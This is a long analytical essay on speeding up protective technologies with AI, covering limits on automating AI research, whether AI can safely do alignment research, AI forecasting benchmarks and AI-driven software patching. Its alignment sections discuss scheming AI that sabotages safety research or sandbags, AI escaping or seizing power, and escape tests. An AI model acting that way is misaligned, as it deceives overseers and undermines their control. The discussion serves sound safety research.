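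The plan's main difficulty is where to draw the line, which a reader of the note asked about. MacAskill compares the rule to laws against financial fraud, which work even though no statute lists every form of fraud. Only a few companies could afford training runs large enough to fall under the rule, so inspectors could audit models during training or work inside the companies. Offenders could go to prison or lose the right to train models. He admits that regulators might miss a dangerous capability, or that outsiders might add one later by further training a permitted model.

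The comparison with fraud is only partly convincing. A court can examine a fraud afterwards and compensate the victims, but nobody can recall a model that has already helped a company build its successor. Regulators would also have more companies to watch as the computation needed for a given level of performance fell. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that it falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a developer could match a restricted model after three years with roughly one twenty-seventh of the computation, so regulators would have to keep lowering the computation limit.

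The plan has a deeper problem if AI can't gain some useful abilities without gaining others. Yudkowsky argues that nobody can build a system that drives red cars but can't drive blue ones. Forecasting and AI research are less alike than that, but a system that can analyse evidence, write software and judge which experiment will succeed has much of what an AI researcher needs. In 2026, Anthropic ran experiments in which AI agents did alignment research, which draws on many of the same skills as capabilities research. AI already has part of this ability, so a rule introduced now would have to limit further improvement. Even if the rule draws an imprecise line, the plan could still slow the capabilities loop as long as inspectors catch the largest and most deliberate attempts to automate AI research.

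### Human work first

Other researchers think AI labour will remain unsafe, unhelpful or both until humans have made radical progress on alignment. Carlsmith attributes the strongest version of this view to MIRI's leadership, citing an early 2024 description of the views of Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. They held that humanity should first enhance human thinking, for instance by running copies of human minds on computers, and leave technical alignment to the smarter people who result. This would probably take a long time, so it would require a sustained worldwide pause.

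A public statement in 2025 called for a global ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement on how to do it safely and with democratic oversight. Mary-Anne Williams, a professor at UNSW Business School, describes it in *Putting the regulatory brakes on the AI superintelligence race*. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the businessman Richard Branson. The ban is compatible with this plan but doesn't depend on it, because it would leave people free to use weaker AI and its conditions don't specify whether humans or AI should do the safety research. Someone who hopes to stay in Carlsmith's sweet spot could therefore support it as readily as someone who shares MIRI's view.

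Williams adds that AI has diagnosed disease and sped up science without superintelligence. This is a good reason to doubt that ordinary benefits require it, but it is less useful for judging whether weaker AI could protect people from a rival who ignores the ban.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith answers the MIRI view by comparing two projects. The first is to build an aligned superintelligence with human labour alone. The second is to build an *alignment MVP* (minimum viable product), a term from the researcher Jan Leike for AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as top human experts. An aligned superintelligence would meet this description, so the alignment MVP can't be the harder project. If humans could complete the first project, they could also complete the second and then have expert AI help with the rest. Carlsmith would support careful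 work on enhancing humans, but he fears it would require a longer pause than the world is likely to manage.

The comparison shows that the alignment MVP is worth attempting, but not that people can build one. A commenter on the essay worried about an unintentional "shell game", in which each hard part of alignment seems to belong to the other stage. If the MVP needs sound long-term judgement, humans must solve much of the problem before they can build it. If it only handles short, limited tasks, humans must still decide whether its work adds up to a safe system. Carlsmith replied that readers could assume the more demanding version, an AI that pursues coherent long-term plans, without changing his analysis much. This makes his position clearer but also closer to MIRI's, because people would have to trust more of the AI's judgement from the start.

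### Can people trust the work?

Carlsmith lists three core objections to relying on AI labour for safety. The first is *evaluation failure*, where people can't get good safety work from an AI because they can't tell whether the work is good. His reply in the later essay depends on the type of work. Some research has a clear score, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks. Some resembles ordinary science, where reviewers can check predictions and run new experiments. The hardest to judge is what he calls conceptual research, such as deciding whether a whole safety strategy makes sense. Experiments and formal proofs help little with this work, so people have to rely on thinking and arguing about it.

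Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the experimental work, because scientists have a good record of judging it. He would then use the automated researchers to improve methods for judging conceptual work. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data and test whether physicists from other fields can reproduce those results with the AI's help. If they can, the same methods might help people judge alignment research they could not assess alone.

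In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt that this is enough, even when the AI has no wish to deceive anyone. The programme has to end in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next AI is scheming, meaning that it is secretly working against its developers. Making that estimate involves tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The research may therefore contain errors that nobody notices, and people may combine even correct results into an overconfident conclusion.

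Suppose, for example, that three studies each have a 10% chance of missing a serious problem. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. If the same AI runs all three and makes the same mistake each time, the chance is 10%. A developer who wrongly assumed independence would underestimate the chance of missing the problem by a factor of 100.

Carlsmith accepts that the final safety case is partly conceptual, but he is cautiously optimistic that an alignment MVP won't require major conceptual advances that experiments can't check. A commenter on the essay raised a difficulty that seems harder to answer. If an AI says that a paper lacks a key idea, a reader can usually check that idea, but the reader can't verify an AI's claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith replied that people face a similar problem when they ask AI for new ways to improve AI capabilities.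 This is true, but a safety team that overlooks a flaw may approve a dangerous system, while a company that overlooks a better design usually just makes slower progress.

The second core objection is *differential sabotage*. A scheming AI could spoil safety research while doing honest work on capabilities, or deliberately do worse research than it could (sandbagging). Carlsmith offers three ways around this. The first AIs capable of expert alignment research might not scheme, especially if they resemble the models of 2025, which he thought were probably not scheming. Researchers might detect and prevent scheming. Or they might get safe work even from a schemer by checking everything it produces and blocking its other options. He finds the last idea frightening and would use it only until scheming can be ruled out. His judgement about the 2025 models may not hold for their successors, so developers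 have to test each new generation.

The third is *dangerous rogue options*, the worry that any AI able to help enough could also escape or take over. Carlsmith replies that automated researchers need only match top human experts, and that people can restrict what these systems can do. He also expects AI capable of takeover to be capable of expert alignment research, so there should be a period when AI can help and people are still in control. One commenter on the essay objected that a million fast-thinking copies of an AI with Stalin's abilities might be better at seizing power than at alignment research. Carlsmith conceded that such a range of capability might exist but doesn't consider it the most likely case.

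His practical objections concern whether people would actually carry out the strategy well:

- **Uneven arrival.** AI may learn to automate capabilities research long before it can automate safety research. Carlsmith replies that the difficulty of judging AI's work will slow capabilities research too, and that companies will spend heavily to overcome it. In the comments he agreed that capabilities research may still be inherently easier to automate.
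- **Too little time.** The capabilities loop may outrun people before AI can help them much. His answer is capability restraint, which he considers extremely important even if automated alignment research succeeds.
- **Too little investment.** Companies may spend their computing power and staff on other things. He has no special answer to this and says only that people must put in the resources.

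The replies on time and investment describe what people should do without showing that they will do it, and a developer with commercial rivals has reasons not to.

### Which problems can wait?

Even a perfectly aligned superintelligence might arrive too late for some purposes. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the common view that everything depends on alignment and that aligned AI would solve the remaining problems. They expect that AI able to replace human researchers would produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, but that human decision-making would not speed up to match. If events had moved ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days.

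They give several reasons why some problems may need attention before superintelligence arrives. Some dangers, like the bioweapons and drone swarms that worry Bostrom, could arise before aligned superintelligence does. Some decisions set precedents, so the first rules on the rights of digital beings or on property in space could be hard to reverse. Some preparations, such as reforming government institutions, take a long time. Some agreements are easier to reach early. Rival powers may accept a deal to share the benefits of AI while none of them knows who will lead, but once one is ahead, it would have little reason to sign.

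A problem can wait for superintelligence if it arises late, no earlier decision locks in the answer, and the solution doesn't need long preparation. Many scientific questions meet these conditions, but agreements on sharing power do not. However capable superintelligence would be, people have to handle problems like these with their own abilities and whatever AI they have at the time. This supports MacAskill's interest in tools for forecasting and negotiation. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want governments to remove rules that make advanced AI needlessly difficult for them to use, so that they benefit sooner when better AI arrives.

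### Do the systems of late 2026 lie in the sweet spot?

The answer may depend on the task. Carlsmith notes that helping people coordinate may require less capability than alignment research. AI is already useful for some experimental safety work. Anthropic found that its agents' best method for reducing deception in a model outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. Those experiments had measurable results, so they are the kind of work Carlsmith expects people to automate first. They don't show that AI can radically improve safety as a whole, because they didn't involve the conceptual judgements that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

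It is harder to tell whether current AI lacks any realistic option of disempowering humanity. No AI has done so, but this is weak evidence, since a system might have the option and not use it. Stronger evidence would come from tests in which researchers instruct AI agents to escape from a secure environment, obtain computing power and avoid detection. If agents often succeed, or if they get past real security without instructions, current AI is closer to having such an option than developers thought. If they fail, that is reassuring only if they were trying their hardest.

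If developers replace their models every few months and each safety project takes a year, AI could pass through the stage where it is capable enough to help but not yet dangerous before anyone has made much use of it. The most useful evidence would be a comparison of how fast models gain dangerous capabilities and how fast developers produce safety results that still hold for the next model.

To test whether AI helps with conceptual work, Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, finding people who can't spot them, and checking whether those people do better with AI help. If they still miss most of the mistakes, AI is not yet in the sweet spot for that work, even if its own arguments seem convincing.

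## How can AI bring a protective technology forward?

Even when AI is good enough to help, somebody still has to collect data, build the protective tool and get people to use it, which takes time. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that people can shorten this delay for the most important applications. The gain from doing so is the *counterfactual speed-up*, which is how much earlier a tool arrives than it would have without the effort.

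Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt don't expect the speed-up to be large. They find it hard to imagine moving an important application forward by decades, and for the most profitable ones the gain may be a few weeks or months. For tools that companies have little reason to build, it could be many months or even years. Small gains can still matter when AI improves quickly, because a safeguard that is ready a few months sooner may arrive before the danger it counters. They think perhaps 30% of people who work on existential risk should make such tools a focus now, and that more than half may do so eventually.

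### Three groups of tools

*Epistemic* tools, such as AI forecasting, help people see problems coming and judge what to do about them. A system with a long record of accurate forecasts could warn a government about a new technology, and two rivals who both trusted it would have less to disagree about.

*Coordination* tools help groups reach agreements that benefit all of them. An AI negotiator could read confidential information from both sides, search a huge number of possible deals and propose one, without revealing either side's secrets to the other.

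*Risk-targeted* tools deal with one danger. For example, AI could screen orders for synthetic DNA to prevent anyone from buying the parts needed to assemble a pandemic virus.

The groups depend on one another. A warning about engineered viruses achieves little unless governments agree to require screening, and requiring it does little until someone has built a screening system that works.

### Four levers

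Forethought describes four ways to bring a protective technology forward. The first is to prepare data and tests. Developers train AI on examples and on tasks they can score, but they have few of either for skills such as negotiation or good judgement. A team could collect records of serious mistakes in past decisions, or save the working notes and conversations that researchers usually throw away, so that later models can learn how people do the work as well as how they write it up. The team also needs a way to grade results. A reliable score allows rapid automatic training, as when AlphaGo improved at Go by playing against itself. It also gives competing developers a target. This work can start before AI is good enough to do the task.

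The second way is to get more out of existing models through scaffolding or post-training. *Scaffolding* is software around a model that gives it tools, divides a job into steps and checks the results. *Post-training* means training a finished model further for a particular job. The next model may make either improvement obsolete, but by then the improvement may have helped at a critical time or produced better training data.

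As AI takes over more research, progress in a field will depend more and more on how much computing power goes to it. If a company can run the equivalent of 10,000 AI researchers, moving 5% of them to pathogen detection adds the equivalent of 500 researchers almost immediately. Few people control such decisions, so the third lever is mostly persuading company leaders and governments in advance.

The last way to bring a protective technology forward is to remove barriers to its adoption, which has little to do with AI. A health agency may have an excellent outbreak detector but not use it because its staff can't interpret the output, its lawyers worry about privacy or nobody trusts the supplier. People can fix these problems in advance by designing a better interface, developing privacy technology, building a trusted brand or preparing the agency to adopt the tool.

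The best way to speed up a protective technology depends on what is delaying it, and an indirect method may be the most effective. For example, if good data is scarce, a prize for better tests might achieve more than collecting the data directly.

### Paying for results

Funders can also increase the demand for protective tools. In a note for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that governments give grants or subsidies, award prizes, make *advance market commitments* or build the tools themselves in an international project. Grants suit early work and teams without money because they fund the attempt. Funders award prizes only for success, so they don't need to know in advance who will succeed.

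An advance market commitment is a promise to buy something that doesn't exist yet. Suppose a negotiation tool costs $20 million to develop, half of all attempts succeed, and customers would pay $30 million for a working version. The expected revenue is $15 million, which is less than the cost, so a developer will not try. If a government promises to buy another $20 million of access, but only if the tool works, the expected revenue rises to $25 million and the attempt becomes worthwhile.

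The government must say exactly what it will pay for, which is difficult. MacAskill suggests technical benchmarks, but a developer might then build a system that passes the benchmark and does little else. This is less of a problem for forecasting than for ethical deliberation, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events, while people disagree about what a right answer to an ethical question would be.

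### An illustrative timeline

Suppose a dangerous capability arrives in month 18. AI makes protection against it feasible in month 16, but by default nobody deploys that protection until month 24. Preparing the data in advance saves three months, and preparing the adopters saves four.

| Case | Danger arrives | Protection in use | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special effort | Month 18 | Month 24 | 6 months |
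| Data prepared | Month 18 | Month 21 | 3 months |
| Data and adopters prepared | Month 18 | Month 17 | None |
| Both prepared, but the work also speeds up the danger | Month 16 | Month 17 | 1 month |

The effort removes seven of the eight months between feasibility and use. AI can't provide the protection before month 16, so the effort can remove at most eight months and give defenders a head start of at most two months.

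In the last case, people are again exposed for one month because the work also brings the danger forward by two months. That is still five months less than without the work. As long as some exposure remains, the work reduces it whenever it brings the protection forward by more months than the danger. However, an earlier danger also leaves less time to prepare every other safeguard, which the table doesn't include.

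The last case also assumes that only the danger speeds up. If the work speeds up AI in general, the protection might also become feasible two months earlier, in month 14. Adopters who were ready by then could be using it in month 15, still a month before the danger arrives.

### How AI forecasting works

Forecasting is a useful example because people have tried most of these methods and measured the results. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked a system from the start-up FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three helper agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes it gave a probability of 7%, citing the more than 200 viruses that cause colds and the lack of national data that could confirm a fall. Most such systems combine an ordinary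 frontier model with a scaffold that guides it through the research.

New forecasting data arrives continuously as events settle old questions. Developers can also give a system a snapshot of past news, ask it about events that have since happened, change its instructions and try again. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe two risks of this approach in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*. The system may find material published after the supposed forecast date, or the underlying model may have learned the outcome in training. Questions about future events avoid both problems, but the answers take longer to arrive. Xu and colleagues consider measurement a central limitation of the field, and they cite one study in which several forecasting systems were at least as accurate with the language model removed.

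A common measure is the *Brier score*. For a yes-or-no question it is

$$(p-o)^2,$$

where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

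The forecasting platform Metaculus combines testing with prizes. Its FutureEval benchmark, which Metaculus (2026) launched in February, includes tournaments for AI forecasters with $175,000 a year in prize money. In the spring round, 173 systems answered 297 scored questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same ones. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the AI systems couldn't copy them. It then compared the combined forecast of the professionals with that of the ten best AI systems, which it had chosen by their results on the other questions. For a question that resolves as yes, the comparison is

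$$100 \times \ln\!\left(\frac{p_{\text{AI}}}{p_{\text{pro}}}\right).$$

A score of −20 means, for example, that the AI team gave 50% to something that happened and the professionals gave it 61%.

### AI and human forecasters in 2026

The AI team's average score against the professionals was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. It reached −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Neither 2026 gap is statistically significant, and the spring margin of error ran from a clear lead for the professionals to a small lead for the AI team. Even so, four of the ten professionals beat every AI system in the summer. The choice of AI systems also mattered, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

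ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. In October 2025, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters had 0.081 (lower is better), according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, also ranked above superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and other forecasting platforms.

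Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, disputes this. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, although teams forecast better. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation from 2024 and plans a new round with superforecasters. Neither objection applies to the Metaculus results, because the professionals answered the same questions in the same weeks as the AI systems and could discuss them.

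The company's other main objection is that AI systems may simply copy market prices. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. An independent check by Dominus (2026) covered ForecastBench entrants with enough resolved market questions to test. It found that 442 did worse than the price they had been given and that none, including the superforecasters, demonstrably did better, so the test gives little reason to prefer superforecasters to AI. But the possibility of copying matters for protective uses, because a government that wants to know how a rival will respond to a new weapon usually has no market price to copy.

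In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best and that the questions covered only about four months. It also reports that a superforecaster team can cost more than $10,000 and take a week to answer a question, while FutureSearch takes about ten minutes and charges a few dollars. So even a system that only matches the best human forecasters could answer thousands of questions that nobody would pay them to answer.

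### Do decision-makers use the forecasts?

Hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy AI forecasts, a co-founder of the forecasting company Preseen says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Another forecasting company, Mantic, has worked for the British government and advises a large American company on likely changes in regulation. Bright Line Watch, which monitors American democracy, publishes AI forecasts beside those of experts in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). None of these cases shows that a forecast changed a public decision.

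Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, suggests in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* that working out how to use forecasts may now be harder than making accurate ones. Officials usually want to know what would happen if they adopted a policy. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such conditional questions about a year earlier and found it significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones.

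Even a good conditional forecast may not show what causes what. If a party tends to win elections when the economy is already weak, its victory will predict a weak economy even if its policies do no harm. Researchers at the institute are studying this with Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

AI forecasters may also be unreliable about AI. Alexander says that human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for instance, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, that year. Some experts regard these errors as a single run of bad luck, since different AI abilities tend to advance together. Others think the usual method, which starts from how often something happened in the past, works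 badly in this field. Forethought most wanted forecasts of new technologies and their strategic effects, which would be the most useful for protection, but current systems are least proven at making them.

### Would the market have built it anyway?

If a company was about to build the same tool, an outside effort achieves little. Suppose that in the timeline another firm would have prepared the data only a month later. The effort then saves one month on data instead of three, so the protection comes into use in month 19 and a month of exposure remains. Investors who see that a funder has paid for a tool may also put their money elsewhere.

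Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) says that these effects can shrink the speed-up, but that the market might take a year or two to adjust, and this delay could cover the critical period. Funders can also choose tools that earn little money, or work that AI will be slow to automate, such as experiments limited by how fast living things grow. A successful demonstration may even attract investors who would otherwise stay away.

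The evidence from AI forecasting is mixed on whether prizes bring a technology forward. Traders can profit from accurate short-term predictions, and four of the start-ups that competed in the Metaculus Cup had raised more than $15 million between them, so prizes of $175,000 a year probably did not bring such systems forward by much. But the Cup's winner was a hobbyist who spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his system, and seven of the ten best systems in the spring FutureEval tournament also came from hobbyists. Modest prizes and a public test can clearly draw in capable people, but nobody has measured how much earlier good AI forecasting arrived because of them.

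The best opportunities are probably forecasts that no trader can profit from, such as the effects of a proposed treaty or the state of a technology in twenty years. Preparing public agencies to use forecasts also earns little money, and somebody has to do it before a crisis. This is one argument for founding a dedicated organisation.

### Will the next model make the work obsolete?

Deep learning made earlier translation software obsolete, and a new AI model could do the same to a carefully built protective tool. Forethought recommends aiming for gains that arrive soon and preferring work that stays useful across several generations of AI. A good dataset is more likely to last than a scaffold that compensates for one model's weaknesses.

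In forecasting, scaffolds have become more valuable, at least for now. In Metaculus' tournament for the second quarter of 2025, the best system using a single simple prompt came second out of 96. In spring 2026, the best such system came 18th out of 173. Metaculus concluded from a survey of 39 developers that the choice of scaffold makes a much larger difference once everyone uses frontier models.

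Astral Codex Ten estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised forecasters. If so, a good scaffold puts its users about six months ahead, and developers must keep improving it to keep that lead. In the timeline above, the whole period of exposure is six months, so even a lead this short could be worth paying for if it came at the right time. The tests stay useful for longer than the scaffolds because Metaculus can put new questions to each new model.

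### Does the work speed up AI in general?

Work meant to improve safety can also advance general AI capability, an effect known as *capability spillover*. Forethought thinks this effect will be very small for applications such as negotiation tools, which are peripheral to core AI research. Such a tool might speed up AI progress by attracting investment to AI, but it might also slow progress by drawing talented people away from more central work.

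The risk is greater for tools that automate alignment research, because alignment research shares so many skills with capabilities research. For these tools, Forethought would weigh the benefit of having them sooner against the benefit of delaying AI progress by not building them. This is the right comparison but hard to make, because people disagree about how much safety researchers would achieve in the extra time.

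Forecasting probably falls between these cases. A list of questions about elections does little to advance AI research, but a scaffold that searches widely, weighs evidence and divides work among several agents could help with many other tasks. A funder worried about spillover could pay for questions, tests and adoption first, and leave the scaffolds to companies that are building them anyway.

Forethought also considers the more ambitious approach of promoting safer ways to build AI itself. For example, developers might favour systems that reason in readable text over systems trained from start to finish in ways that are harder to inspect. This choice could influence everything people build later, but it might also speed up AI as a whole more than work on a single application would.

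### Could the tools help a small group seize power?

Forethought itself raises this objection. Tools that help people cooperate could help a small clique gain and keep power. Tools for making binding commitments could start a race to extort others with credible threats, or could lock in important choices before people understand them well enough. The appendices cover the other three objections at length, but not this one.

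An AI negotiator that helps two states agree on a treaty may benefit everyone, but the same tool could help a few generals agree on a coup and check that none of them will back out. Making the tool widely available only partly solves this problem, because a small group of plotters may need it for only a few weeks, and their opponents are too numerous and scattered to organise that quickly.

A coordination tool that checks whether states are keeping a published treaty gives little help to conspirators, but an AI with the power to enforce agreements could be disastrous in the wrong hands. Funders could start with verification tools and require outside inspection before they pay for enforcement tools. Unequal access is also a concern for forecasting. Preseen's co-founder told Hürriyet Daily News that he was a little scared that Russia or China might have better systems.

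## Has AI helped defenders more than attackers so far?

Cybersecurity is the best place to look for an answer, partly because it is one of the few fields in which people count both repairs and attacks. Defenders and attackers also use the same skill, since someone who finds a flaw in a program can repair it or use it to break in. Better AI therefore helps both sides, and the outcome depends on who gets it first and how quickly they act.

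### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department, ran a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. Forty-two teams competed in the semifinal, and seven reached the final in August 2025. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), each finalist's system worked on its own for about 143 hours on 53 challenges built from open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for language models. The organisers wrote most of the flaws themselves, basing them on old ones, so that a model couldn't reproduce the answer from its training data.

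A system could earn up to 2 points for an input that triggered a flaw, and up to 6 for a *patch*, a code change that removes the flaw and leaves the program working. The last answers submitted earned half the points, and a system that submitted many wrong answers lost part of its score. The scoring therefore favoured teams that repaired flaws quickly over teams that only found them.

Most teams combined language models with fuzzing, an older method that feeds a program huge numbers of inputs until one causes a fault. Trail of Bits, the security firm that came second, avoided the most advanced reasoning models because its engineers believed mid-range models would be enough if people first divided the work into well-defined steps. Their result supports the view that some protective work doesn't need anything close to superintelligence, at least where a computer can check each answer.

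Together the systems found 54 (86%) and patched 43 (68%) of the 63 planted flaws, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the cost at about $152 per successful task, which could be a patch, a proof that a flaw exists, or a correct judgement on somebody else's report. The seven teams spent $359,000 in all and patched 43 planted flaws and 11 real ones, so each repaired flaw cost about $6,600. A single system might do it for less, since several teams could spend money on the same flaw. Even $6,600 compares well with the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting a flaw, which range from hundreds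 to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

All 11 patches for real flaws were for programs written in Java. The teams patched none of the six real flaws they found in C programs. DARPA then offered $1.4 million in further prizes for using the systems on important software, and by March 2026 the finalists had found another 83 flaws, Cybersecurity Dive reports. The contest was a good test of whether AI can write patches, but it couldn't test whether anyone would install them.

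### Restricted access to stronger models

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic (2026) announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company gave Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and others access to the model through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix important software before attackers had similar AI.

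Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that some 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity within about a month. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Recorded Future (2026) notes that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser after testing Mythos Preview, compared with 22 after its earlier tests with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's result is the most convincing because Mozilla owns the code, employs the engineers and controls the updates, so it can fix the flaws and make its browser safer by itself.

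Open-source software is harder to repair because many projects depend on a few volunteers, called maintainers. Anthropic used its models to search more than 1,000 such projects for vulnerabilities and has published its progress since May. The first column of the table combines its May report with totals that Coopersmith (2026) quoted the next day in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The second column uses the public count that Anthropic (2026) updated in November.

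| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the findings by November and confirmed 94% as real flaws, although this includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Repairs are limited by how quickly people can reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report, and by how soon a maintainer has time to fix it. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. In *Security Stagflation*, the Center for Internet Security links similar backlogs to the closure of programmes that paid for reports of flaws, including one run by the widely used cURL project.

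Anthropic's own figures call for some caution. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, compared Anthropic's published records with one another about five months into the project. Anthropic claimed 421 patched flaws, but its detailed ledger showed only 202. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company lowered some of its totals in November after finding that many reported flaws were duplicates. Anthropic may also miss some patches, because maintainers don't always announce them.

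Anthropic wrote in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks on average to patch. That average can only include flaws that have been patched, and 455 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched at the time. The totals in the table show that maintainers patched about three flaws a day between May and November. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to patch the 4,458 reported flaws that remained, even if nobody reported another. The backlog is also a security risk, because anyone who stole the reports would have a list of unpatched flaws to exploit.

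### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI runs a similar programme, Daybreak, but has put more of the effort into repairs. "Vulnerability reports, on their own, do not protect anyone," it wrote in *Daybreak* (2026). In one part of the programme, Patch the Planet, security researchers use OpenAI's models to confirm each flaw, remove duplicates and test a patch before they contact the maintainer.

OpenAI lists the results for 65 open-source projects in *Daybreak*. The researchers identified 1,885 issues and produced 661 patches, of which maintainers accepted 458. About 24% of the issues therefore ended in an accepted repair, double the share of Anthropic's reported flaws that had a patch by November. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI counts issues before anyone has fully checked them, which lowers its share, and works closely with projects that agreed to take part, which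 probably raises it. Still, one would expect the higher share, since maintainers have much less to do when they receive a tested patch than when they receive a description of a problem.

OpenAI also sells a tool, Codex Security, that searches a customer's own code for flaws. By June 2026, human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 of its findings as fixed, while software had classed over 500,000 as fixed. The smaller number is safer to rely on. Anthropic's customers used a similar tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, a speed the company attributes largely to customers working on code they control. OpenAI's published results don't include patching times.

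### From a patch to a protected computer

A flaw in a program leaves each computer running the old version exposed until someone installs a patch on that computer. Before that can happen, someone must find the flaw, confirm it, tell the maintainer, write and test a patch, and release it. Releasing the patch can increase the danger for a while, because attackers can study the change to learn what it repairs. For this reason, researchers usually wait about 45 days after a patch appears before they publish the details of the flaw.

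AI has made the early steps much faster, but installing patches is still slow. Verizon's 2026 study of security breaches covers more than 13,000 organisations and looks at the most urgent flaws, those that attackers were already known to be using. Organisations took a median of 43 days to patch one fully, up from 32 a year earlier, and completely fixed only 26% of them, down from 38%, CyberScoop reports. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data predate the surge in flaws found with AI, so AI didn't cause the slowdown. But it has added to the workload of organisations that were already falling behind.

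Health-care organisations take 491 days on average to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days elsewhere, according to an official at ARPA-H, the American health research agency that helped to run the AI Cyber Challenge. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* quotes her figures beside the contest's 45-minute average. In a hospital, even writing a patch instantly would remove only a small part of the delay.

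### How long does the head start last?

Restricted access gives defenders a *head start*, a period in which they have a capability that most attackers lack. They can use it to find and repair flaws that others can't yet find. The head start ends when attackers can use a comparable model. This is most certain to happen if somebody releases a comparable *open-weight* model, which anyone can download, run and modify. Users can remove its safeguards, and its developer can't withdraw it.

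*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimates this gap. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks, then estimated when the best closed models had reached the same level. GLM-5.2 was about 4 months behind on the short tasks and nearly 7 months behind on the simulated attacks. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. AISI trusts the short-task result more because it had many more short tasks than simulated attacks.

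A head start of four to seven months is roughly 120 to 210 days. If a maintainer takes two weeks to write a patch and a typical organisation takes 43 days to install it, those 57 days leave at least two months to find and confirm the flaw. The head start is therefore long enough for a well-run company that acts at once, but too short for a hospital that needs 491 days or an open-source project where months pass before anyone looks at a flaw. Since 43 days is a median, half of the cases take longer, and an attacker needs only one unpatched machine.

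The head start is also shorter for anyone who gets access late. In June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and health care (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). They started almost two months after the first partners. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced tools, and most of them had no part in the programme. OpenAI has since offered $1 billion in subsidised access to groups such as local governments and community banks. This should help those that have the staff to use it.

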